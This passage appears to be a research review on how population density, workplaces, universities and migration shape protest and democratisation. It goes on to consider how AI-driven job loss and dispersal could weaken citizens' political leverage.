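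Street layout could matter even where density does not. Pedestrians pass posters, stalls and neighbours that drivers miss. In *Walk and Be Moved*, Knudsen and Clark (2013) found that American neighbourhoods where more people walk tend to have more social movement organisations, such as environmental and human rights groups. But they counted organisations, and an organisation's address does not show where its members live or whether they protest. Activists may also prefer to live in walkable neighbourhoods, and organisations may rent offices there for the same reasons as other tenants. To show that the streets themselves matter, researchers would need to compare neighbourhoods before and after they gain pavements or lose them to a motorway.

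### Protest and political change

Even large protests in a city may change nothing. *Transforming Cities* (Glaeser and Steinberg, 2016) describes three ways cities might lead to better or more democratic government.

Glaeser and Steinberg (2016) argue that cities make uprisings easier to organise and more effective. The few people who want to topple a regime can find each other in a city. Police can single out fewer individuals in a large crowd, and buildings obstruct tanks. Journalists are nearby, and soldiers who have lived among the residents may be reluctant to shoot at them. Glaeser and Steinberg acknowledge that rulers can also watch people more easily in cities, but they argue that most dictators are not competent enough to do it well. That judgement depends on the technology available. Dorward, Fox and Hoelscher (2025), in *Urbanisation, democracy, and political regime transformations*,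 note that new surveillance tools have made it increasingly practical to repress selected people in cities.

The second is that city-dwellers might want democracy more. They gain from trade and new ideas, which dictators tend to stifle. But they also suffer more from crime and contagious disease, and may welcome a strong ruler who promises to deal with both. The third is that city life might give people the skills and connections they need to improve their government. Glaeser and Steinberg find good support only for the first idea. They cite 26 centuries of urban revolts and Wallace's finding that dictatorships are much more likely to fall in urbanised societies.

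A long list of urban revolts can exaggerate the link between cities and revolt. Rulers and treasuries have usually been in cities, so successful revolts would tend to end there wherever they began. Chroniclers have usually been there too, so revolts that failed in a remote valley may have left no record.

Glaeser and Steinberg also report that countries that were more urban in 1960 were more democratic over the next forty years, even among countries that started out equally democratic. The link weakened after they accounted for income, education and oil. Dorward and colleagues found a similar link in data that covered 161 countries by 2020. But when they compared each country with itself over time and allowed for worldwide trends, neither urban share nor urban scale was associated with its level of democracy. This suggests that some lasting feature of countries, such as their history, made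 them both more urban and more democratic.

Dorward and colleagues found a different pattern for changes in democracy. They counted the years each country spent in a sustained move towards or away from democracy, meaning one that shifted its score by at least a tenth of the scale. Larger urban populations went with more years of movement towards democracy over the following decade. Their estimate implies that if a country's urban population doubles while its urban share stays the same, it will spend about 2.6 times as many years democratising, although anything from about 1.4 to 5 times would fit the data. A higher urban share went with slightly fewer years democratising.

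The link between urban scale and moves towards autocracy depended on which democracy index the study used. When the sample was limited to low- and middle-income countries, the main index showed no clear link between urban scale and moves towards either democracy or autocracy. Such moves also need not end in a new regime or involve protest; a president may, for instance, loosen censorship to please foreign lenders. The study did not measure protest, so it cannot show whether crowds were responsible.

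There are reasons to expect large cities to produce change, but they don't establish what kind. China has some of the world's largest cities, and its government has stayed in power by directing money to them and repressing protest. In a review of research on African cities, Nathan (2025) argues that widespread informal work and weak states make it hard for citizens to unite behind coherent policy demands. For example, street traders and casual labourers who protest together may agree that the president should leave office but agree on little else.

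### Distance from the capital

A crowd outside the presidential palace can do things that an equally large crowd elsewhere cannot, such as stop ministers from reaching their offices. Location therefore affects a crowd's leverage as well as its coordination. Glaeser and Steinberg think this is probably the most important way large cities help revolutions. Tunisia's revolution began in Sidi Bouzid, a town in the interior, but President Ben Ali fled only after large protests reached Tunis.

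Campante, Do and Guimarães (2019) developed this idea in *Capital Cities, Conflict, and Misgovernance*. They assumed that rulers behave better when they fear being overthrown, and that an uprising is less of a threat the farther it is from the capital. If so, conflict should be more likely to break out near the capital, where it has a better chance of success, and rulers whose capital is far from most of the population should govern worse. They found both patterns in data from many countries. Bad government could also be the cause of an isolated capital, since a government that rules badly has more reason to put its capital far from the population.

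Myanmar's generals appear to have moved their government to distance it from potential protesters. In November 2005 they began moving it from Yangon, the largest city, to Naypyidaw, a new city about 320 kilometres to the north. The official reason was a more central location, but outsiders have also suggested astrology and fear of invasion or of Yangon's people. Two years later, Buddhist monks led tens of thousands of people through Yangon, and soldiers crushed the protests while the ministries kept working undisturbed in Naypyidaw.

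The move may have helped the generals, but Yangon's history suggests they might have stayed in power without it. In 1988, when Yangon was still the capital, far larger protests filled its streets, and the army killed thousands of people and kept power. After the coup of February 2021, crowds also gathered in the new capital, Naypyidaw. The generals had needed to bring their staff there, and many civil servants in the city refused to work.

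In a democracy, distance may also weaken more ordinary kinds of pressure than protest, such as news coverage and voting. *Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability, and Corruption* (Campante and Do 2014) compares US states by how far their residents live from the state capital. States with isolated capitals had more corruption. Newspapers whose readers lived farther from the capital covered state politics less, and people farther away knew less about state politics and voted less in state elections. But there are only fifty states, and those where most people live near the capital, like Massachusetts, differ in many other ways from those where most people don't, like Illinois.

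The result also suggests that dispersion could weaken people politically without making it harder for them to meet. If a million people left a capital for a city of equal size on the far side of the country, they could organise as easily as before, but their rulers might find them easier to ignore.

### If one population spread out

Countries with larger urban populations have more protests, but this does not show that a country whose cities emptied would have fewer. Fox and Bell found the effect of urban scale by comparing countries with the same urban share. If one such country has twice as many city-dwellers as another, it also has twice as many people altogether. Its extra protests may come from this larger total population, which brings more employers, local governments and disputes. Fox and Bell left total population out of their model because urban scale and urban share together determine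 it exactly. The findings of Dorward and colleagues on regime change have the same ambiguity.

When people move from a country's cities to its countryside, its urban population and urban share both fall. Suppose a country of 50 million goes from 60 to 54 percent urban, so that its urban population drops from 30 to 27 million. Fox and Bell's comparison between countries implies that the smaller urban population would reduce protests by about 4 percent, while the lower urban share would increase them by about 6 percent. The net rise of 2 percent is too small to distinguish from no change. Their estimates from changes within countries imply a rise of about 23 percent.

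The 23 percent estimate should not be used as a forecast, because it comes from countries that were urbanising. Urban share has risen in almost every country since the Second World War, so the data contain very few cases of a population leaving its cities. Applying the estimate to such a case assumes that the process works the same way in reverse, which it may not. A village family that moves to the city gains a clinic and a school, and its children may be less inclined to protest as a result. If the grandchildren later lose their jobs and leave, they will not have the same reasons to be content.

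The effect would also depend on who left. In Dorward and Hoelscher's surveys, people aged 50 and over had 40 to 46 percent lower odds of having protested than those under 30. If retired people moved to the coast and the young stayed, a city could lose a tenth of its residents but few of its protesters. Those who left might also keep their ties or form new ones, as the displaced workers of Paris did before the Commune. Comparisons between places cannot detect these ties, because they do not distinguish a town of recent arrivals who all know one another from a town of strangers.

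A better test would follow people before and after they left a city and compare them with similar people who stayed. Ideally, something outside their control would decide who left, such as a housing lottery or the closure of a large employer. The researchers would need to ask whether the movers still went to protests, how far they travelled and who they went with.

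## Workplaces as meeting places and as sources of leverage

Bekker's figures on South African protest suggest that what people do in a place may matter more than how crowded it is. A large employer brings the same people together every working day and depends on their work, so they can harm it by stopping. Few other places give people both regular contact and economic leverage. Choir members meet every week but have no such leverage, while lorry drivers can cause shortages in shops if enough of them stop work, but they spend the day alone in their cabs.

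People who lose their jobs to AI lose both daily contact with coworkers and the leverage their work gave them. The effect on their political power would depend on which mattered more, and most of the historical evidence does not separate the two.

### Colleagues who disagree

People have less choice over their colleagues than over their friends or neighbours, because employers do the hiring. In *The Workplace as a Context for Cross-Cutting Political Discourse* (2006), Diana Mutz and Jeffery Mondak used surveys of American adults to compare the settings in which people talk about politics. They found more conversation across political lines at work than in settings such as the neighbourhood or a place of worship. People who had these conversations also knew more about the reasons for opposing views and were more tolerant of those who held them.

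Researchers quoted in Legally Sociable's *Comparing neighborhood partisan segregation to workplace partisan segregation* (2025) compared Americans' colleagues with their 15 nearest neighbours and found workplaces only slightly less sorted by party than neighbourhoods. But they measured who was nearby, whereas Mutz and Mondak measured who talked to each other. Colleagues usually have to speak, while neighbours can avoid each other for years. This may be why a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *What our workplaces reveal about political division* thinks workplaces may be among the last places where Americans of different parties regularly deal with one another.

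In *Reflections On Hearing The Other Side, In Theory And In Practice*, Mutz describes a trade-off in which people who hear more opposing opinions tend to take less part in politics. Someone who sees merit in both sides may have less urge to campaign for either, and may not want to fall out with a colleague over an election. These reasons matter less when the grievance is about the job. Two welders who vote for opposing parties may both want higher pay, so a workplace could be a good place to organise a strike even if it is a poor place to recruit party activists.

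Work also gives people practice at acting together. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace* describes the workplace as somewhere people can learn civic skills and move on to political action. Somebody who has chaired a difficult staff meeting can probably chair a strike committee. But colleagues meet on premises that their employer owns, under managers who can watch them and dismiss an organiser. Their employer doesn't control outside meeting places such as church halls, though these may bring fewer people together.

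### What workers can stop

The harm a strike does depends on who relies on the strikers. Suppose a car factory has 2,000 workers, of whom 50 make axles. If those 50 stop, the other 1,950 will have nothing to do once the stock of axles runs out. Strikes idled other workers often enough in British engineering and metalworking between 1920 and 1970 that *The Hidden Effects of Company Strikes* (Hart and Singleton, 2026) is devoted to them. Fifty people are also easier to organise than 2,000, so workers with a lot of leverage can manage with less coordination.

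The sociologist Adaner Usmani built a theory of democracy on both roles of the workplace. In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), published on the Marxist Sociology blog, Usmani argues that the state defers to the rich because it needs the revenue their investments generate. A single rich investor can therefore put pressure on the state, while the poor can disrupt the economy only by acting together. As an economy develops, more of the poor may work in industries that others rely on, or in large workplaces where they can organise more easily, and they then gain influence over the state.

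Usmani tested this with data on dozens of countries over much of the modern period, measuring disruptive capacity as the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. All else being equal, countries became more democratic as this share rose. Strong landlords hindered democratization, partly because many relied on coerced labour.

The measure captures where unions have traditionally been strong, but it mixes very different kinds of work. A steelworks may employ thousands of people at one site, while a building firm may send its workers out in crews of six. If working close together were essential, steelworkers should have contributed much more to democracy than builders and lorry drivers, but the combined share cannot show whether they did.

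### Who led the movements that brought democracy

In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) summarise their study of mass opposition movements from 1900 to 2006. They compared how often democracy followed movements dominated by different social groups. Democracy was more likely to follow when industrial workers dominated than when any other group did, or when there was no mass movement. The urban middle classes also seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker. Movements led by peasants rarely brought democracy.

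Dahlum and colleagues think industrial workers did well because they often wanted democracy and could coordinate through unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties. An earlier version of the study, *Who Revolt?*, found that the link between urban groups and democracy was stronger in urban societies than in rural ones. Nearness could explain this, but urban societies also tend to have more industry to shut down and better-established unions. Workers may also be readier to lead a revolt when a regime already looks weak. The study includes tests for this kind of reverse influence, and its result for workers held up much better than its result for the middle class.

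Dahlum and colleagues suggest that peasant movements may have a poor record because peasants lacked either the power to change the regime or the wish to install a democracy. The record is therefore not clear support for Marx's comparison of peasants to a sack of potatoes. Some peasants certainly had the power. Peasants from villages scattered across an enormous area made up most of the army with which the Chinese Communists took over the country in 1949. China did not become a democracy, so their victory would count as a failure in a study of democratisation, even though it took extraordinary coordination.

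Alliances may matter as much as any single group. In *Joining forces*, Dahlum (2023) found that movements that drew on many social groups were more likely to overthrow authoritarian regimes and to leave more democratic institutions behind, and that their size did not explain this. A broad alliance can disrupt several parts of the economy at once and is more likely to include friends and relatives of people who work for the regime.

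El Salvador had two revolts against the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez. The 1932 revolt was largely limited to peasants, and the army killed thousands of people in suppressing it. In 1944, industrial workers, public employees, peasants and the urban middle classes joined the "Strike of Fallen Arms", and Martínez fell. The revolts differed in tactics as well as in the breadth of their alliances, since the rebels had used violence in 1932. Another officer seized power within months of Martínez's fall, so the strike did not secure a democracy.

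### Factories that employ fewer people

Manufacturing may also affect whether a revolt begins, and whether it is peaceful. In *Manufacturing Dissent*, Butcher and Svensson (2016) studied the start of violent and nonviolent campaigns around the world from 1960 to 2006, and protests in Africa from 1990 to 2009. Nonviolent conflict was more likely to begin in countries where manufacturing made up a larger share of the economy. They argue that industry creates large social networks that the state depends on economically, which gives people an alternative to taking up arms.

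According to *Manufacturing Dissent*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, these networks link people of different regions and ethnic groups who have moved to the same city to work. The digest reports that the results were less pronounced in Africa, but that even there a slight increase in manufacturing was associated with a roughly 15 percent higher likelihood of nonviolent resistance, including in poor, authoritarian states. The figure is hard to use because the digest does not define "slight". Such campaigns are also rare, so a 15 percent increase is small in absolute terms. If a country had a 2 percent chance of one starting in a given year, the increase would raise it to 2.3 percent.

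Butcher and Svensson measured manufacturing's share of output, not of jobs. From 1960 to 2006, countries with more industrial output usually had more industrial workers too. But a country that built many factories run by AI and robots would score higher on manufacturing while adding almost no workers who could strike. Applying the finding to that country would predict more peaceful uprisings, even though the explanation for the finding predicts fewer. Usmani's measure counts workers, so it would capture the loss of industrial jobs.

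### Universities

Universities can help to distinguish the effects of meeting from those of leverage, because they gather thousands of people who produce little that others need urgently. If students stop attending lectures, they mainly harm themselves. Any effect of universities on protest is therefore more likely to come from people meeting there than from the power to halt production.

*Chaos on Campus* (Dahlum and Wig 2020) divides 62 countries in Africa and Central America into small squares of land and uses data from 1991 to 2016 to examine whether protest increased in squares that gained universities. It compares changes in protest rather than levels, because governments tend to build universities in towns that already have more of everything. For example, if protests rise from two to five a year in a square with a new university, and from two to three in a similar square without one,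 the method attributes two extra protests a year to the university.

Places that gained universities had more protests. Dahlum and Wig looked for signs that these places were already developing differently and found none, so they regard the effect as causal. University-related protests were more common in dictatorships, and protests in places with universities were more likely to be about democracy and human rights. These findings are some of the best evidence that people can organise without controlling production, provided they have somewhere to meet.

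Universities differ from other meeting places in who attends them and what they teach. Their students are mostly young, have flexible hours and may have chosen their subject because of their politics. In *Activist disciplines*, Weidmann and Rulis (2025) found that protest in autocracies was more likely in cities with institutions focused on the arts and humanities. A campus's role as a meeting place would not by itself explain why the subject matters. Weidmann and Rulis suggest that subjects outside science and technology attract more progressive students, deal with more sensitive topics and often teach how successful movements work.

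More protest also does not mean more success, and the evidence that a meeting place is enough to start a protest is much stronger than the evidence that it is enough to win one. Kurzman and Leahey (2004), in *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996*, found that countries where more adults had higher education made greater gains in democracy in the later period. But most of those adults had left university and were working as teachers, lawyers, doctors or officials, so they had educated friends and also work they could withhold.

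### Miners and dockers

Some of the world's most persistent strikers have lived far from any large city. In 1954, Clark Kerr and Abraham Siegel compared strikes by industry in eleven countries and found that miners, dockers and sailors struck the most. They attributed this to the workers' isolation from the rest of society and to the unpleasantness of their jobs, according to the reference entry *Kerr–Siegel hypothesis*. In a pit village, nearly everyone has the same employer and the same complaints. Few other jobs are available, and there are few outsiders to urge moderation.

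Such a village is remote but dense in the sense that matters for the models of Granovetter and Chwe, because its people see each other constantly and mostly know each other's friends. If Kerr and Siegel were right, a population could leave the cities and become more militant, as long as it settled in close groups. They ranked farm workers among the least likely to strike. Farm workers were also isolated from the city, but they were often isolated from one another as well.

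Critics, including Edwards (1977), challenged the hypothesis. Many dockers lived in the middle of Liverpool, London or Hamburg. They count as isolated only if the term also covers people who mix mainly with others like themselves, and a definition that loose can be made to fit almost any strike-prone group. The hypothesis also cannot explain by itself why some pits struck often and others rarely. In Britain between the wars, some of the features Kerr and Siegel described did affect how often individual pits went on strike, but only weakly. This is a reason to narrow the hypothesis, but not to reject it.

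Leverage is a rival explanation, since miners controlled a country's fuel and dockers controlled its trade, but it does not fit every case either. Railway workers could also bring a country to a halt, yet they came near the bottom of Kerr and Siegel's ranking, perhaps because many governments employed them or restricted their right to strike.

The British miners' strikes of 1972 and 1984–85 show that close-knit communities can lose a strike when others can manage without their work. The 1972 national strike led to power cuts within weeks, and the miners won a large pay rise. Before the 1984–85 strike, the government built up large stocks of coal, and power stations burned far more oil during the strike. Many mining villages, among the best-organised communities in the country, held out for almost a year with communal kitchens and collections. But the country avoided power cuts, and the miners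 went back to work without an agreement. The comparison isn't clean, because most Nottinghamshire miners kept working in 1984, so the union was less united than in 1972.

### If nobody needs the work

AI could permanently remove most workers' leverage, as the coal stocks temporarily did to the miners. It might then not matter whether people scattered, since withholding their labor would have no effect wherever they lived.

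In the essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti argues that a group has power only if it can coordinate and can also either use violence or withdraw its work.

| Group | Has vital work to withhold | Can coordinate | Has power, on Borretti's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval peasants | Yes | No, because they were poor, illiterate and dispersed | No |
| Soviet citizens | Yes | No, because the state censored and watched communication | No |
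| Citizens of industrial democracies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People after AI does all vital work | No | Perhaps, unless AI surveillance prevents it | No |

The argument applies even without mass unemployment. People might move into jobs where customers value having a human do the work, such as therapy, craft brewing or live performance. But Borretti points out that little would happen if all the world's personal chefs went on strike. Violence would not help either if armed drones could defeat people with rifles.

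A yes-or-no formula is too crude for history, because English peasants managed to march on London in 1381 and employers can need some workers much more than others. Borretti also raises a more serious difficulty, which is that rich countries have already moved most of their workers into services without becoming dictatorships. He answers that the remaining physical work is as vital as ever. Services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, but strikes in the rest can still paralyse the country, and office workers benefit from the power of dockers and lorry drivers. He dislikes this answer because it is hard to falsify. It implies that democracy might look healthy until AI replaced the last essential workers.

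Automation could increase workers' leverage before eliminating it. Suppose a port needs 1,000 workers, and automation reduces them to 100. Those 100 can still stop all the cargo, and they have only a tenth as many people to organise. Each has more leverage than before, until the port replaces them too. The other 900 have to hope that the 100 will use their position for everyone's benefit and not just for a pay rise. A count of strikes or of days lost might give little warning that the leverage is about to disappear.

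Kulveit and colleagues think people may underestimate the loss for a similar reason. They distinguish deliberate control over society, through votes and purchases, from the influence people have because governments and companies cannot function without them. Nobody has seen a society without the second kind of influence, so its importance is easy to overlook. They argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

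The economist Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. If AI and robots ended elites' dependence on the rest of the population, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to pay for a universal basic income. AI companies might even acquire the power that workers had lost, since they could in effect go on strike against a country by cutting off services it relied on. Carvalho presents these outcomes as tail risks, meaning that they are unlikely but would be very bad.

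Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens, though it still needs people to work and serve in the army. Saudi Arabia's rulers have kept power without national elections, but they have also spent heavily on their citizens, which suggests that they still fear discontent. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions in which they arose, and Borretti thinks such inertia is the most likely reason his prediction might fail.

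### What people could still withhold

Even if employers needed no workers, people would not lose all their leverage at once. They could still vote, spend money and block roads, and human soldiers and officials could refuse to obey for as long as governments relied on them.

People can vote without having a job or meeting anyone, but where a party's supporters live can still affect how many seats it wins. Suppose a party has 20 percent of the voters in a country with 100 equal districts, each electing whoever gets the most votes. The party wins no seats if its supporters are spread evenly and a larger party is ahead everywhere. If its supporters are concentrated enough to make up 51 percent of the voters in some districts, it could win 39 seats. Under proportional representation, it would get about 20 seats in either case.

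Votes count only while the people in power accept the result. A president who has lost an election may leave office because workers strike, crowds protest, or generals stop taking orders. If AI weakened all of these pressures, countries might keep holding elections out of habit, but voters would have no way to enforce the results.

Consumers also have some leverage. According to Kulveit and colleagues, household spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and people can boycott a company from anywhere. But most people get their money from work. If they came to depend on state payments instead, a government they angered could cut those payments. Companies would also care less about losing human customers if they sold more to each other's AI systems.

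A boycott is easier to sustain when people can see that others are keeping to it. Customers scattered across a continent can refuse to buy a phone, but they can't see who else is refusing. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the city's bus passengers, stopped riding the buses in December 1955 to protest segregation. They met in churches, shared cars and could see the buses going past nearly empty. They kept up the boycott for more than a year, until a court ruling ended segregation on the buses.

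Physical obstruction needs people in a particular place, but not always a large number of them or a city. In February 2020, a small group of Mohawk protesters camped beside a railway line near Belleville, Ontario, to support another Indigenous nation's fight against a gas pipeline. The railway company shut down its network in eastern Canada in response. The blockade lasted about two and a half weeks, until police cleared it. If an economy came to depend on data centres and the power lines that supply them, people who lived nearby could have more leverage than a crowd in the capital, though police could arrest them more easily than a crowd of 200,000.

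Every form of pressure described so far depends partly on what police and soldiers are willing to do. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, unions called a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. Civil servants can refuse orders at their desks without living near the public, but they are more likely to do so if they know that others will.

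How far soldiers come from the protesters' area can matter as much as how far apart the protesters live. An article in Diplomatic Courier on nonviolent resistance describes people recognising relatives, neighbours or business associates in the crowds. Soldiers are more likely to have such ties if they come from the same area. In Beijing in May 1989, residents stopped army convoys by surrounding them and talking to the soldiers. Two weeks later, troops, many of them from distant provinces, shot their way into the city.

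Armies also have their own interests. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* argues that an army that has long been a major political force will try to protect its position whoever takes power. Its officers may abandon a ruler to save themselves, even if they have no sympathy for the protesters. They can do this only while the ruler needs them rather than drones, which have no careers to protect or relatives among the protesters.

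The order in which AI replaces people could therefore matter a great deal. If AI replaced factory and office workers before it replaced soldiers and police, strikes would lose their force, but crowds could still win over soldiers. Living close together would then matter more than it does now, because people would have to rely on forms of pressure that require them to gather in person. If AI replaced soldiers and police as well, people could still gather, but there would be no soldiers or police who could refuse orders to act against them.

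## Whether people move away when jobs disappear

Job losses scatter a population only if people move away. Economists have studied whether they do for decades, because moving to an area with more jobs is one way workers can recover from a local slump. Past slumps give some idea of what people might do if AI took their jobs, though by late 2026 there was little sign that it had taken many.

### Fewer openings for young office workers

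*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026, found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the gap as an early warning, not as proof that AI is the cause. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

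Other American studies only partly agree. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, again because people took longer to find work, not because more of them lost it. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

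Juniors can also become a smaller share of a company's staff without job cuts. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, examined 154 million employment records from 41 countries. After companies adopted generative AI, juniors' share of the staff at their foreign affiliates fell, mainly because the number of senior employees there grew.

The effects seem strongest in rich cities with a lot of office work. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found that up to May 2026, unemployment claims from workers in occupations exposed to AI had not surged statewide, but in the San Francisco Bay Area they had risen sharply and stayed high. Claims probably understate the problem, because young people who have never had a job usually cannot claim.

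Indeed Hiring Lab scored American metropolitan areas by the share of skills in a typical local job advert that generative AI could transform. San Jose ranked highest, at 59 percent, followed by Seattle, then Washington, D.C., San Francisco and Austin. Gadsden, Alabama, was among the lowest, at about 41 percent. Exposure also varies within Beijing, where it is concentrated in the core districts and low in the outer suburbs, according to *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026).

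Exposed jobs may change without disappearing, but Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* projects that AI will put 9.3 million American jobs at risk within two to five years, with Silicon Valley the worst affected of the major metropolitan areas. The plausible range is 2.7 to 19.5 million, and the projection leaves out any jobs that AI creates, so it is a better guide to where jobs might be lost than to how many. Fortune (2026) compares the threat to these places with the loss of factory jobs to China, which kept unemployment high in cities like Detroit while the national rate stayed fairly low.

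The farm machines that Marx described replaced labourers in the countryside, but the jobs most exposed to AI are in big cities. If people followed the remaining work, some would move out of cities instead of into them.

### If computers could do every job

The evidence up to 2026 concerns AI that does some tasks well. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power.

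Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which doesn't. As computing power grows, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside computers. Firms may leave some supplementary work entirely to people because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

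Wages then depend on the cost of computing. If the computing needed to do an accountant's work costs $30 an hour, no firm will pay an accountant more than that. In the model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, but they grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose wages make up $15 trillion of a $25 trillion economy, or 60 percent. If the economy grows tenfold while wages only double, their share drops to 12 percent, and with further growth it approaches zero.

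This model does not predict mass unemployment, and it does not include geography. Waiters and musicians need customers nearby, so a city could survive on supplementary work alone, but its workers would have little leverage. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

How suddenly people lose their old jobs depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to shift to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is working out how to automate each task, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly once AI can do its last remaining task. A slow decline gives young people time to choose another city before they settle, while a sudden one affects people who already have homes and children at school.

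### Leaving and not arriving

In the classic study of how people respond to local job losses, Blanchard and Katz (1992) looked at US states. After a state lost jobs, its unemployment rate rose and then returned to normal within about five to seven years. The lost jobs did not come back, so most of this recovery came from migration. They estimated that for every 100 jobs lost, migration left the state with about 65 fewer workers within a year. This is the strongest evidence that people scatter when work disappears, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to job losses from AI. The workers could move to other states where employers were still hiring. And Blanchard and Katz inferred migration from the number of workers missing, so they could not tell whether people had left or had never moved in.

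Suppose 50,000 people leave a city every year and another 50,000 move in. The city will shrink by 10,000 a year if departures rise to 60,000 or if arrivals fall to 40,000. If departures rise, an extra 10,000 people a year move away from their friends and neighbours. If arrivals fall, no extra residents leave, but the population gets older because people who move for work tend to be young. That may still reduce protest, since in the African surveys by Dorward and Hoelscher, people over 50 were much less likely to have taken part.

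Competition from Chinese imports provides a more recent test. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that population changed little in the areas that lost the most factory work. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and compared commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market. A zone one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports lost about one in seven of its manufacturing jobs, relative to other zones. Standard economic models predict that many of its residents would leave.

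People did not move away from the exposed zones. The working-age population there grew by 3 to 5 percent more than elsewhere, depending on the method. Former factory workers became less likely to take a job in another zone, and many grew old where they were. By 2019 other industries had more than replaced the lost jobs, mostly with work in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. But the new jobs went mainly to young adults and immigrants who had never worked in the United States before. The share of working-age people with a job was still about one percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been. *Places versus People* also reports that migration into and out of the exposed zones was still depressed in 2019.

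Two decades may be too short a period to capture all the departures. Autor and colleagues note that many cities in the Midwest and Northeast lost a lot of people after 1960, but often only decades after their industries began to decline. Children who grow up in a town with few jobs may leave even if their parents never do. In the zones exposed to Chinese imports, the number of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by 1 to 2 percent in the first five or six years, then recovered.

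*Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) compared how robots and Chinese imports affected migration in 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2015, and found that their effects differed.

| Effect on an exposed area | Chinese imports | Industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | Fell | Fell |
| Jobs in other industries | Steady or rose | Fell |
| People moving in | No clear change | Fell |
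| Working-age population | No clear change | Grew more slowly |

One extra robot per thousand workers reduced population growth by 0.78 percentage points a decade. The average zone grew by 9.3 percent, so a zone with 500,000 working-age people would have gained about 42,600 in a decade instead of 46,500. The entire slowdown came from fewer people moving in. Robots did not cause more people to leave, and fewer residents than before moved away to places less than 300 miles away.

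Faber and colleagues attribute the difference to jobs outside the factories. Robots also reduced employment in shops and in business and professional services. This hurt highly skilled workers, whose decisions about where to live responded more than twice as strongly as other people's. The population effect appeared only in zones whose neighbours had many highly skilled residents, who might otherwise have moved in. Chinese imports did not reduce service jobs, or even added to them, so skilled workers still had reason to come. One possible reason is that imports saved firms and customers enough money to spend more on other local work, while robots saved too little.

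AI could resemble either case. It affects skilled office workers, who are the most willing to move, and it seems to have reduced hiring more than it has increased dismissals. Both suggest that cities like San Francisco would lose people mainly because graduates stopped coming. A graduate who would have moved there from Ohio might instead stay near family and school friends, with a less scattered network than if the job had existed. But if AI makes some services so cheap that people spend much more on others, new work could replace the old, as it did after Chinese imports increased, and people might keep moving to these cities.

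### People who could live anywhere

Nearly everyone in these studies needed to earn a living. If people lived on state payments or investments instead, as retired people already do, they would not need to stay in one place or move to another for work.

In the mid-2010s, only about 3 or 4 percent of Americans over 65 moved house in a year, compared with around 13 percent of younger people, according to the US Administration for Community Living's annual profile of older Americans. About three in five of the older people who moved stayed in the same county. Roughly one in six, or only about one in 200 of all older people, came from another state or from abroad.

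Some people who move far away also end up living close together. The Villages, a retirement community in Florida, was the centre of the fastest-growing metropolitan area in the United States between 2010 and 2020. Its residents left their old neighbours, but an organiser can still reach them in one place. Pensioners are also a powerful political force in many countries.

Retired people are an imperfect guide to what a 30-year-old without a job would do. Many own their homes, want to be near grandchildren and need a familiar doctor. A better comparison is a cash study run by OpenResearch, an American non-profit. From late 2020 it paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to another 2,000. People who got the larger payment were somewhat more likely to move to a different neighbourhood. But a new neighbourhood may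 be only a mile from the old one, and most recipients still had jobs. They also knew that the money would stop after three years, so they could not rely on it to support a permanent move somewhere remote.

Remote workers kept their income and were partly free to live elsewhere. In *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities*, Ramani and Bloom (2021) used postal and property data to see where Americans went during the pandemic. People and businesses left the dense centres of large cities for the suburbs around them, and much less often for smaller cities. Ramani and Bloom think this is because most people who worked from home expected to spend part of the week at the office.

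Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Someone who travels 30 minutes each way, five days a week, spends five hours commuting. With three days at the office, the same five hours allow a journey of 50 minutes each way. At 40 miles an hour, that means living 33 miles from work instead of 20. With one office day a week the distance rises to 100 miles, and with none there is no limit. Hybrid work therefore lets people live farther from the office but still limits the distance, whereas losing a job removes the limit, so the pandemic is a weak test of what would happen if work disappeared.

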